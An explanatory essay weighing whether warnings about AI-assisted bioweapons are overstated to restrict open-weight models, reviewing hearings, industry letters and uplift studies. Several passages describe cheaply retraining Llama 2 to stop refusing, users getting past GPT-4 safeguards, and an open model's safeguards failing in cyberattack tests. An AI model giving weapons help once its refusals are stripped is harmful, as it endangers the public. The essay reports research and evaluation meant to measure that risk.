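# Is the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons overstated to justify restricting open models?

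## What is the charge, and who stands to gain on each side?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Since 2023, some biosecurity researchers and heads of companies that build these models have warned that a capable enough model could help people with little training make biological weapons. Models that anyone can download are a particular concern because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Critics reply that the evidence is thin. Some add that the warning is convenient for the companies behind it, since they mostly sell access to models that nobody can download.

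### The terms of the dispute

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets users in through an app, a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. (Many people call this "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for releases that include the training data and code as well.)

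Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. They hold better on closed models, according to an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or bioweapons work and can shut down a user's account. A downloaded model has no such filter, and its developer cannot revoke access to it. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

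Much of the argument depends on two further terms, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually a search engine. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already create. A chatbot that repeats what Wikipedia explains may look alarming in a demonstration but add almost no risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes judging open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models and existing technology, and attributes some of the disagreement between earlier studies to unstated assumptions about the baseline.

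### The warnings of 2023 and the first replies

Biology entered the American debate on AI policy largely through two Senate hearings. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name the capabilities that should trigger licensing. Altman, saying he was offering only a first thought, named a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and one that "could help create novel biological agents." According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he also said that new rules should not stop open-source models, small companies or individual researchers, and that he wanted licensing for future systems, not the models available then. Senator Richard Durbin remarked on how unusual it was for large companies to plead for regulation,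 though IBM's witness told the same hearing that she saw no need for a new agency.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the full biological warning two months later. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the hard steps in making a weapon, which take knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks." Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that the models of the time filled in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from this, he wrote that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years if developers did not put guardrails in place. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) also reported that AI could not yet help build such a weapon and that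 Amodei classed the danger as "medium-term."

He asked for mandatory safety testing before release, tighter security along the supply chain from chips to trained models, and funding for the science of measurement, but not a ban on open models. He mentioned open models by name once, saying that bad actors might repurpose them if powerful enough ones appeared. He also listed "uncontrolled release" among the ways a trained system could leak abroad, which a suspicious reader could take as aimed at open weights.

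The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that sells no models, went further, arguing that for some highly capable models of the near future the risks of opening them might outweigh the benefits. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, presented that view alongside one from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur. Ng said that companies that would rather not compete with open source were trying to persuade policymakers that AI is so dangerous that large models need licenses. This is the classic accusation about motive, but Ng was talking about the dangers of AI in general, and the passage does not mention biology.

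The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, brought the argument to bioweapons in April 2024. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* complains that experts spent 2023 telling policymakers that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy," that some called for banning open-source models altogether, and that the same community had since reversed its position. As proof, ITIF cited a report from the research organization RAND, a study by OpenAI and a finding by a commission Congress had set up, all of which put the added risk from language models at little or nothing. University researchers reached a similar view after looking for evidence that open models help bad actors more than closed models or non-AI tools do. They found very little, according to Princeton Engineering (2024).

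ITIF's argument is fair against the more excitable claims of 2023, but it doesn't refute Amodei, whom it quoted. The RAND sentence ITIF relied on is about the "current generation" of models, which Amodei had already told the Senate was unreliable. His forecast was for 2025 and 2026, so experiments on 2023 models could not refute it.

### Three claims inside one charge

People who say that companies overstate the bioweapons risk in order to restrict open models are usually making three claims at once:

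- Present risk: the models people can use today add little to what a would-be attacker could already do.
- Future risk: the models of the next few years will go on adding little.
- Motive: companies issue the warnings, or inflate them, to burden their competitors.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company could exaggerate today's danger for gain and still be right about the danger three years later. A professor with nothing to sell could be sincere but wrong about the danger both now and later. ITIF's evidence was about present risk, while Ng's charge was about motive. Experiments can test the claims about risk, but testing the claim about motive requires looking at who gains and whether the companies behaved as they would if they cared only about that gain.

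Ng described what is generally called regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some of its firms, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Licensing is a textbook way to do this because a large firm can afford to comply and a small one may not be able to.

### Does the motive fit what the companies did?

Closed-model companies have an interest in limits on open weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. Every American company that sells access to a closed model stood to benefit. Anthropic had a lot at stake, since Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put its valuation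 at $965 billion in May 2026, with a stock market listing in preparation.

On July 24, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and about twenty other firms and groups published an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Constantin called them the closed-model leaders "who would gain most from a crackdown" (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026), and for a day or so their absence seemed to illustrate the charge of self-interest perfectly.

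Google and OpenAI added their names before the weekend was over, and by August 3 the list had passed 270 companies and organizations, with Anthropic still missing. The late signatures are weak evidence of good faith, because signing commits nobody to releasing anything and, as Axios pointed out, OpenAI and Google still depend on the same closed business model that Anthropic was left to defend alone. But they do weaken the claim that closed-model companies are acting as a bloc. That leaves a charge against Anthropic alone, which White House AI adviser David Sacks and others have accused of using safety to defend its business.

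The fight was also hardly about bioweapons. The complaint in Washington was that Chinese labs had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distillation. The signatories of the letter concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because nobody controls the weights after release, but the only threat they discuss in any detail is cyberattack, and they don't mention biology. Anyone who thinks bioweapons are the pretext for restricting open models has to explain why the restriction that seemed closest in 2026 rested mainly on other grounds.

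Amodei answered on July 27 in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal." Biological risk was part of what he called his secondary concern, after the military use of AI by authoritarian governments. He worried that a capable model might let an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas a defense takes years to deploy even in the best case, as with the Covid vaccines. To address this risk, he wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

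A skeptic can fairly reply that the commercial interest remains even without a call for a ban. Amodei also supports tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would slow the Chinese labs that make the strongest open rivals to Claude. Mandatory testing could favor closed models too. If regulators test a model together with its safeguards, a company that can filter queries and close accounts will pass more easily than one whose users can remove the safeguards.

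Other facts count against the motive charge. OpenAI itself published one of ITIF's best pieces of evidence, a study finding that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift. This should not count for too much, because a finding that a product is nearly harmless also helps to sell it. OpenAI later released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Amodei gave his warning three years before Kimi K3 made open models a pressing problem for American companies.

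Many of the people who warn about AI-enabled bioweapons have no model to sell. Amodei's testimony cites similar concerns that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, raised with the Senate in March 2023. ITIF's list of alarmists includes the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Tom Inglesby, who directs a center for health security at Johns Hopkins University and came to the subject from pandemic preparedness, advised the Senate in November 2023 on how to guard against the harms of AI. The other two witnesses at Amodei's hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), are academics. Amodei mentions that all three witnesses had signed a public statement, but it was about the long-term risks of AI and not about biology.

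Critics read Anthropic's record on legislation in opposite ways. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that the company has watered down bills in the past and should push harder for strict rules. A firm that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have little reason to weaken it, but a firm could have another commercial motive for doing so, which is to keep its own costs down.

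The letter's signatories also stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it would lose customers in China under the export controls Amodei wants. Meta has released open weights since 2023. Microsoft rents out computing power to people who run models, Hugging Face hosts the models for download, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would rather build on a free model than pay for a closed one. DoorDash and Spotify mostly buy AI, so they benefit from cheaper suppliers.

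### Huang against Amodei

By autumn, press coverage had narrowed the dispute to two men, one of them Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. He had launched the July letter with his first post on X, saying that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. In September, several leaders of AI companies called for outside governance of the technology. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Huang dismissed the worries as "made up." He was responding to fears about AI in general, including a claim that it could kill everyone by 2030, so quoting the remark as a verdict on bioweapons stretches its meaning.

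Anthropic then published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on September 29. The report found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build working cyberattacks on its own. The model's safeguards failed in most of the simulated tests, and the techniques that defeated them did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic had a clear conflict of interest, since it was comparing a competitor's product with its own and found its own better. But the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no competing product, had published an assessment twelve days earlier that rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

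Z.ai, which has an interest in openness, had also worried. In August it held back the weights and gave selected partners access first. An AI governance researcher whom Baptista and Chen interviewed knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. In late October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities, Lambert (2026), who has written about open models for years, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* These concerns about hacking make it harder to dismiss every warning about open weights as salesmanship, but they are not evidence that a language model helps anyone grow a pathogen.

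The accusation has continued since these episodes. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, repeats it in a subtitle about why the top AI companies are "trying to stop" a revolution that would empower the public. The subtitle treats the accusation as fact, although Amodei denies it and OpenAI and Google signed a letter opposing such efforts.

### What a proven motive would change

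Suppose a leaked memo showed that an AI company planned to use the threat of bioweapons to scare lawmakers away from open models. The memo would establish the company's motive, but it would not be evidence about the risk. Neither would proof that the company was sincere. Whether a model helps a novice make a bioweapon depends on the model, the novice and the laboratory, not on anyone's reasons for raising the alarm.

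Motive does matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word. In 2023 Amodei described Anthropic's study to the Senate only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings for more. There are good reasons not to publish the details of such work, but outsiders could not check it, so it was reasonable for them to give it less weight because of the company's interest. The signatories of the July letter deserve the same skepticism. They assert that openness strengthens defenders but cite no experiment. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed to him at least as likely, and he cited none either. Motive matters less for a published study with a comparison group, because readers can examine the design no matter who paid for it. Researchers can measure whether a novice with a language model gets further than a novice with a search engine, and from 2023 on several groups set out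 to do so.

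## What did the first experiments show?

The first experiments tested models from 2023, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the results are out of date, but they shaped the dispute. Supporters of limits on open weights cited early demonstrations in which chatbots gave alarming answers, and ITIF based much of its reply on two studies from January 2024. Most of the demonstrations did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet search. The two studies did, but they mainly tested models that still had their safeguards.

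### An open model without its refusals

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported on a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seventeen people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, played bioterrorists trying to find out how to obtain a virus that caused a past pandemic. The organizers picked one that would probably fail to spread today because most people have some immunity to its descendants. Participants questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. One was the standard chat version. Outside developers had retrained the other, nicknamed "Spicy," to stop refusing requests, and the team had then trained it further on virology papers.

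The organizers told participants to state their murderous intentions openly. A real terrorist would be unlikely to do this, but the team wanted to learn about future models with near-perfect safeguards. Llama 2 reliably refused only blatant requests, so the team used those to make it behave like such a model. Meta's version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. No participant collected all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, although one came very close. The team then tested the Spicy model themselves and found that it could supply each missing piece if someone asked the right question. However, users had to recognize its false answers, and participants had wasted a lot of time on invented facts and citations.

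The paper makes a good case that safeguards on open weights can be removed cheaply. It estimates that the computing cost about $5 million for training Llama 2 and $200 for retraining it to stop refusing. The case for added biological risk is much weaker. All but one of the participants found the Spicy model much more helpful, but they were comparing it with a model that refused most of their requests. No group worked with the internet alone, so the experiment didn't measure uplift over a search engine, which is the comparison that matters for marginal risk.

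Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that a model helps people understand a complex subject and quickly judge whether a plan is feasible, and that this ease changes what people attempt. They did not claim that models reveal otherwise unattainable information. They also wrote that openly releasing the models of the time arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future models would. They proposed that developers who release the weights of those future models, or fail to secure them, be liable for catastrophes that follow.

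### The missing control group

The sharpest criticism came from *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The Centre for the Governance of AI had argued in a paper that opening some highly capable models might be too risky. 1a3orn followed that paper's references on bioweapons and asked whether the model provides information that people could not easily find elsewhere, and whether a lack of that information is what stops people from making a weapon. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb, 1a3orn pointed out, is getting refined uranium, so nobody needs to censor physics textbooks.

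None of the references passed. Some led back to statements by Anthropic, which rested on data that outsiders could not see. Another was an overview that called the risks "still largely speculative." In the only experiment, students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic, but there was no comparison group. Several other policy papers cited the same experiment. Largely the same researchers ran the hackathon, which also had no comparison group.

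1a3orn also rewrote the hackathon paper's defense, replacing language models with Google search and setting it in a world where people had previously relied on printed journals. The passage read just as well, yet few people would accept it as a case for outlawing search engines. This is a good argument. Libraries and search engines also make information easier to use, so that alone cannot justify a restriction. Supporters of a restriction have to show how much easier the model makes it, which the hackathon could not do.

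One of the hackathon paper's authors, speaking only for themselves, replied beneath the essay and conceded its main point, that without a Google control the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team had discussed such a control beforehand and decided against it. But the author stood by the claim about future models, and asked skeptics whether they would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years. Anyone who expects models to speed up ordinary biology needs a reason to think weapons work would be different. 1a3orn answered that models might speed up all lab work a little, much as Excel did, and that this would probably be good for the world overall.

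*Propaganda or Science* also questions the motives of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that had funded the hackathon and much of the network behind the citations. Its grants included about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where several of the hackathon's authors worked, and at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The essay suggests that Open Philanthropy may have been sincerely curious and, through an oversight, funded experiments that could not answer its question, or that it may have wanted papers to cite in support of a ban on open models that it already favored. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between.

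Readers disputed this in the comments. One, who had worked for a year and a half at another organization with Open Philanthropy funding, could recall only one case of the funder proposing a project. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper the essay cites approvingly, which argues that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. Others pointed out that the governance paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to release. The grants are real, but the essay has no evidence of what the funder intended. The charge also differs from regulatory capture, since a grantmaker has no closed model to protect from competition.

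### RAND's teams

In January 2024, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reported the comparison that the hackathon lacked, between teams with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three researchers planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

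Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's overall score, which RAND called viability, was the square root of its biological score multiplied by its operational score. This method penalizes lopsided plans: scores of 3 and 3 give 3.0, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2. Mouton and colleagues reported these scores for the twelve teams:

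| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan came near a score of 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range began. In the fourth scenario, both teams with a model beat the internet-only team, but that team had spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise.

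Refusals explain part of the result. Model A declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and one team said it "defaulted to using Google instead." Model B answered more freely, but its users had to check what it told them, and one team thought the model might have slowed them down. The model B team in the first scenario was pleased with the help it got but received the lowest score of the twelve. That is a reason to be wary of the hackathon participants' praise for the Spicy model, since people can feel helped without producing a better plan.

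RAND added three more teams, which all worked on the third scenario with a model. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. This doesn't support the fear that a 2023 model could make up for not knowing biology, although RAND had no similar team without a model for comparison.

The third extra team was skilled at getting around safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that this was almost double the average of the regular teams with a model in the same scenario. He attributed the success partly to the team's experience with language models and partly to its skill in reading the academic literature "about those models." But Mouton and colleagues at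 RAND wrote that the literature was about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, and that skill at defeating safeguards had not affected the team's performance. Walsh seems to have misread this detail. In RAND's account, three diligent people got further by reading published biology than by asking the chatbot, which is different from expert users getting more out of the model.

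The top score may also be too high. Only four judges scored this plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it at about 4.7, below an ordinary team's 5.11. Walsh and RAND agree that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

### What RAND's numbers can rule out

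A p-value of 0.64 does not show that the models had no effect. A confidence interval is more useful here, since it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The scores in the table are enough to calculate one. The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.34 for the four internet-only scores and 0.99 for the eight scores with a model. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, combines these into a standard error:

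√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46

The standard error of 0.46 is roughly how far chance alone would typically move the gap between the averages. Dividing the observed gap of −0.22 by the standard error gives a t-value of about −0.49, the same as RAND's. Because there were so few teams, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points.

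So RAND's study could not rule out that the models made plans more than a point worse, or as much as 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the internet-only average from 3.5 to 4.3, which is moderate on a nine-point scale. The study did give fairly good evidence against a large gain, such as one that would turn a hopeless plan into a workable one. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect one of 0.22.

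They also cited history to show how hard biological attacks are. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about 50 years, 36 used a biological weapon. The report gives this share as 0.0001%, but the correct figure is about 0.02%, more than 150 times as much. That is still tiny, and the median death toll of the 36 attacks was zero. However, a record of small, failed attacks is weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophic one, which is what biosecurity researchers mainly worry about.

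### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared later the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people at student level who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent so nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. Graders did not know who had used the model.

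Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI suspected that this might be partly because the model tends to write long answers. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster and found the tasks about as difficult as those without it did. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

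The experts gained more than the students, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and those who used it spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its safeguards. The experts' larger gain could have come from their training, from the lack of refusals or from both. The research version is the most interesting part of the study for the debate about open weights, because it is the closest thing in the study to an open model whose users have removed the safeguards. Few outsiders could have run such a test. Walsh points out that independent funding does not give researchers access to unreleased or modified models, while a company that tests its own model will always face suspicion of a conflict of interest.

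### The disputed correction

Whether OpenAI's result counts as significant depends on whether it is corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests, reaching about 40% for ten independent tests when there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each one must reach 0.5% instead of 5%. OpenAI tested every measure separately for each task and group, making dozens of comparisons, and none was significant after the correction.

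A footnote adds that the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction. It does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. That correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and Marcus argued that a single test of total accuracy would have shown that it does. He thought the mistake was probably inadvertent but made the risk look smaller than the data suggested.

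He is right about the main test, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, experts with the model were more likely to reach a worrying score of 8, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the outcomes are not independent. A few stronger biologists in the group with the model could have raised its results on every task. He also highlights one task on which four of 25 experts with the model reached that score, against one of 25 without it. Chance alone would put at least four of those five successes in the group with the model about 17% of the time.

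Walsh criticized the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing, and a model's help with the later steps would not show up in the score.

The company also probably wasn't trying to scare lawmakers about AI and bioweapons, because if it had been, it would hardly have left a statistically significant result in a footnote.

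### What "no significant uplift" means

Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small study. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that conventional p-values can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favor. One of the alternatives he recommends is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide on the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. RAND's data rule out a one-point gain in its scores but not a half-point gain, so the result depends on how small a gain would matter.

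Nobody had settled how large a gain would be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged this and called for research on thresholds. It also pointed out that standard statistics mainly protect against false alarms, but that in a warning system for bioweapons, missing a danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

The two studies therefore support a limited version of the skeptics' claim about present risk. The models of 2023 did not make planning a biological attack much easier for people who already had the internet, though they may have helped a little. The studies are even weaker evidence about open weights, and neither was a good basis for concluding that open release adds no risk. RAND did not test any model without guardrails, and it warned that future versions might be more capable and less restricted. OpenAI tested one with 25 experts and found its largest gain in accuracy in that test.

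Both studies also left untested whether anyone could carry out the work, since RAND's judges scored plans and OpenAI's graders scored written answers. RAND cited Andrew Ng's observation that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. OpenAI found that a quick search already turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips, yet bioterrorism remained rare. It took this as a sign that laboratory access and expertise were the more likely bottleneck.

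If that is correct, even a clear gain on a written test could overstate the danger, because a better plan is of little use to someone who cannot grow cells. But written tests could also understate it. The hackathon author who replied to 1a3orn recalled that, as a beginner in a synthetic biology lab, they mostly asked questions such as how to check whether an experiment had worked. They would have taken these to a senior graduate student, and a language model could probably answer them. Such help matters most when something goes wrong in the lab, and nobody in either study was doing lab work. Researchers later disagreed about how far a model can replace practical experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025) took the more alarmed side in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND itself published.

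## Has the evidence changed as models have improved?

The evidence has changed a lot for work at a computer and much less for work in a laboratory. People with little biology training who used models from 2025 answered hard biology questions far better than people who had only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, which used models of about the same age, very few novices finished the main series of tasks, with or without a model. How worrying this is depends on an older dispute about what stops people from making biological weapons.

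### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. It argued that the research was limited. Of the four studies it listed on whether chatbots help people plan an attack, one had no internet-only comparison, Anthropic had not fully reported the methods of another, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three. The paper also argued that knowing how to make a pathogen is only an early step towards an attack, which requires materials, equipment and trained people as well. It cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

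The argument is weakest where it infers low risk from thin evidence. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment on how a chatbot's help affects the later steps in the chain, and they left the question open for future models. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, so this side has commercial interests too.

Brent and McKelvey dispute that the later links are so hard. They argue that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

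The biggest gap in their case is that nobody tested that guidance in a laboratory. Two specialists knew what to ask and could recognize a correct answer, and a novice might manage neither. The bomber's example also only partly supports their argument, because he succeeded in 2011 without a language model. If written instructions were enough for him, hands-on skill is a lower barrier than Peppin and colleagues believe, but a chatbot also adds less to what a determined person can already find. His success also gives little indication of how many others tried and failed.

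### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer computing problems, each with or without models. Participants with access could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

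Accuracy was just over 17% for novices with models and about 5% for those without, so models made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The gain is still large, and far clearer than anything in the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI.

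Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 0.277, compared with 0.222 for experts and 0.051 for novices with only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model, so we cannot infer how novices with models would compare with experts who also had one.

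On one benchmark, models made no clear difference to novices, who scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Everyone in that test had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If they are right, models help partly by finding the right source. However, an error in the instructions makes this result less reliable than the others.

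Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This weakens the contrast between open and closed models, because closed models are safer only if their safeguards work. But the participants were answering test questions, which look less suspicious than a plan for an attack, and the result reflects the safeguards of mid-2025.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks, including keeping cells alive, that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models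 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The result most favorable to the models was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded and 55.3% of people without them did (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created. The tests also counted only differences in the models' favor, and counting differences in both directions would roughly double the p-values.

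After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubling it, or having no effect. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

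The trial could easily have missed a real gain on the core tasks. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete them, but far fewer did. With so few successes, even a doubling of the odds would have reached statistical significance only about 36% of the time. The trial also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the board that cleared it for publication. Critics of those companies can quote the trial's main result, so its publication is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry wants the public to see only frightening evidence.

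*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory whose results leaned the other way. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab were asked to carry out a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in its group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the model contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the trial as a pilot and did not claim statistical significance.

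### Why the results differ

The central estimates from the computer and laboratory results are far apart, at about 3.5 and 1.4 times, but their intervals overlap slightly. At the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, accuracy would rise from 5% to about 12%, a factor of 2.4, while the laboratory interval extends to 2.62. A true gain of about two and a half times would therefore fit both.

Some of that difference is probably real. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. The models gave Hong and colleagues' participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For a DNA assembly task, they often gave the wrong sequences and materials, and novices would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical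 techniques are easier to learn by watching.

The participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at. On computer-based tests, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492, while the novices using them scored 0.253. More practiced users or better interfaces could close some of this gap without any improvement in the models.

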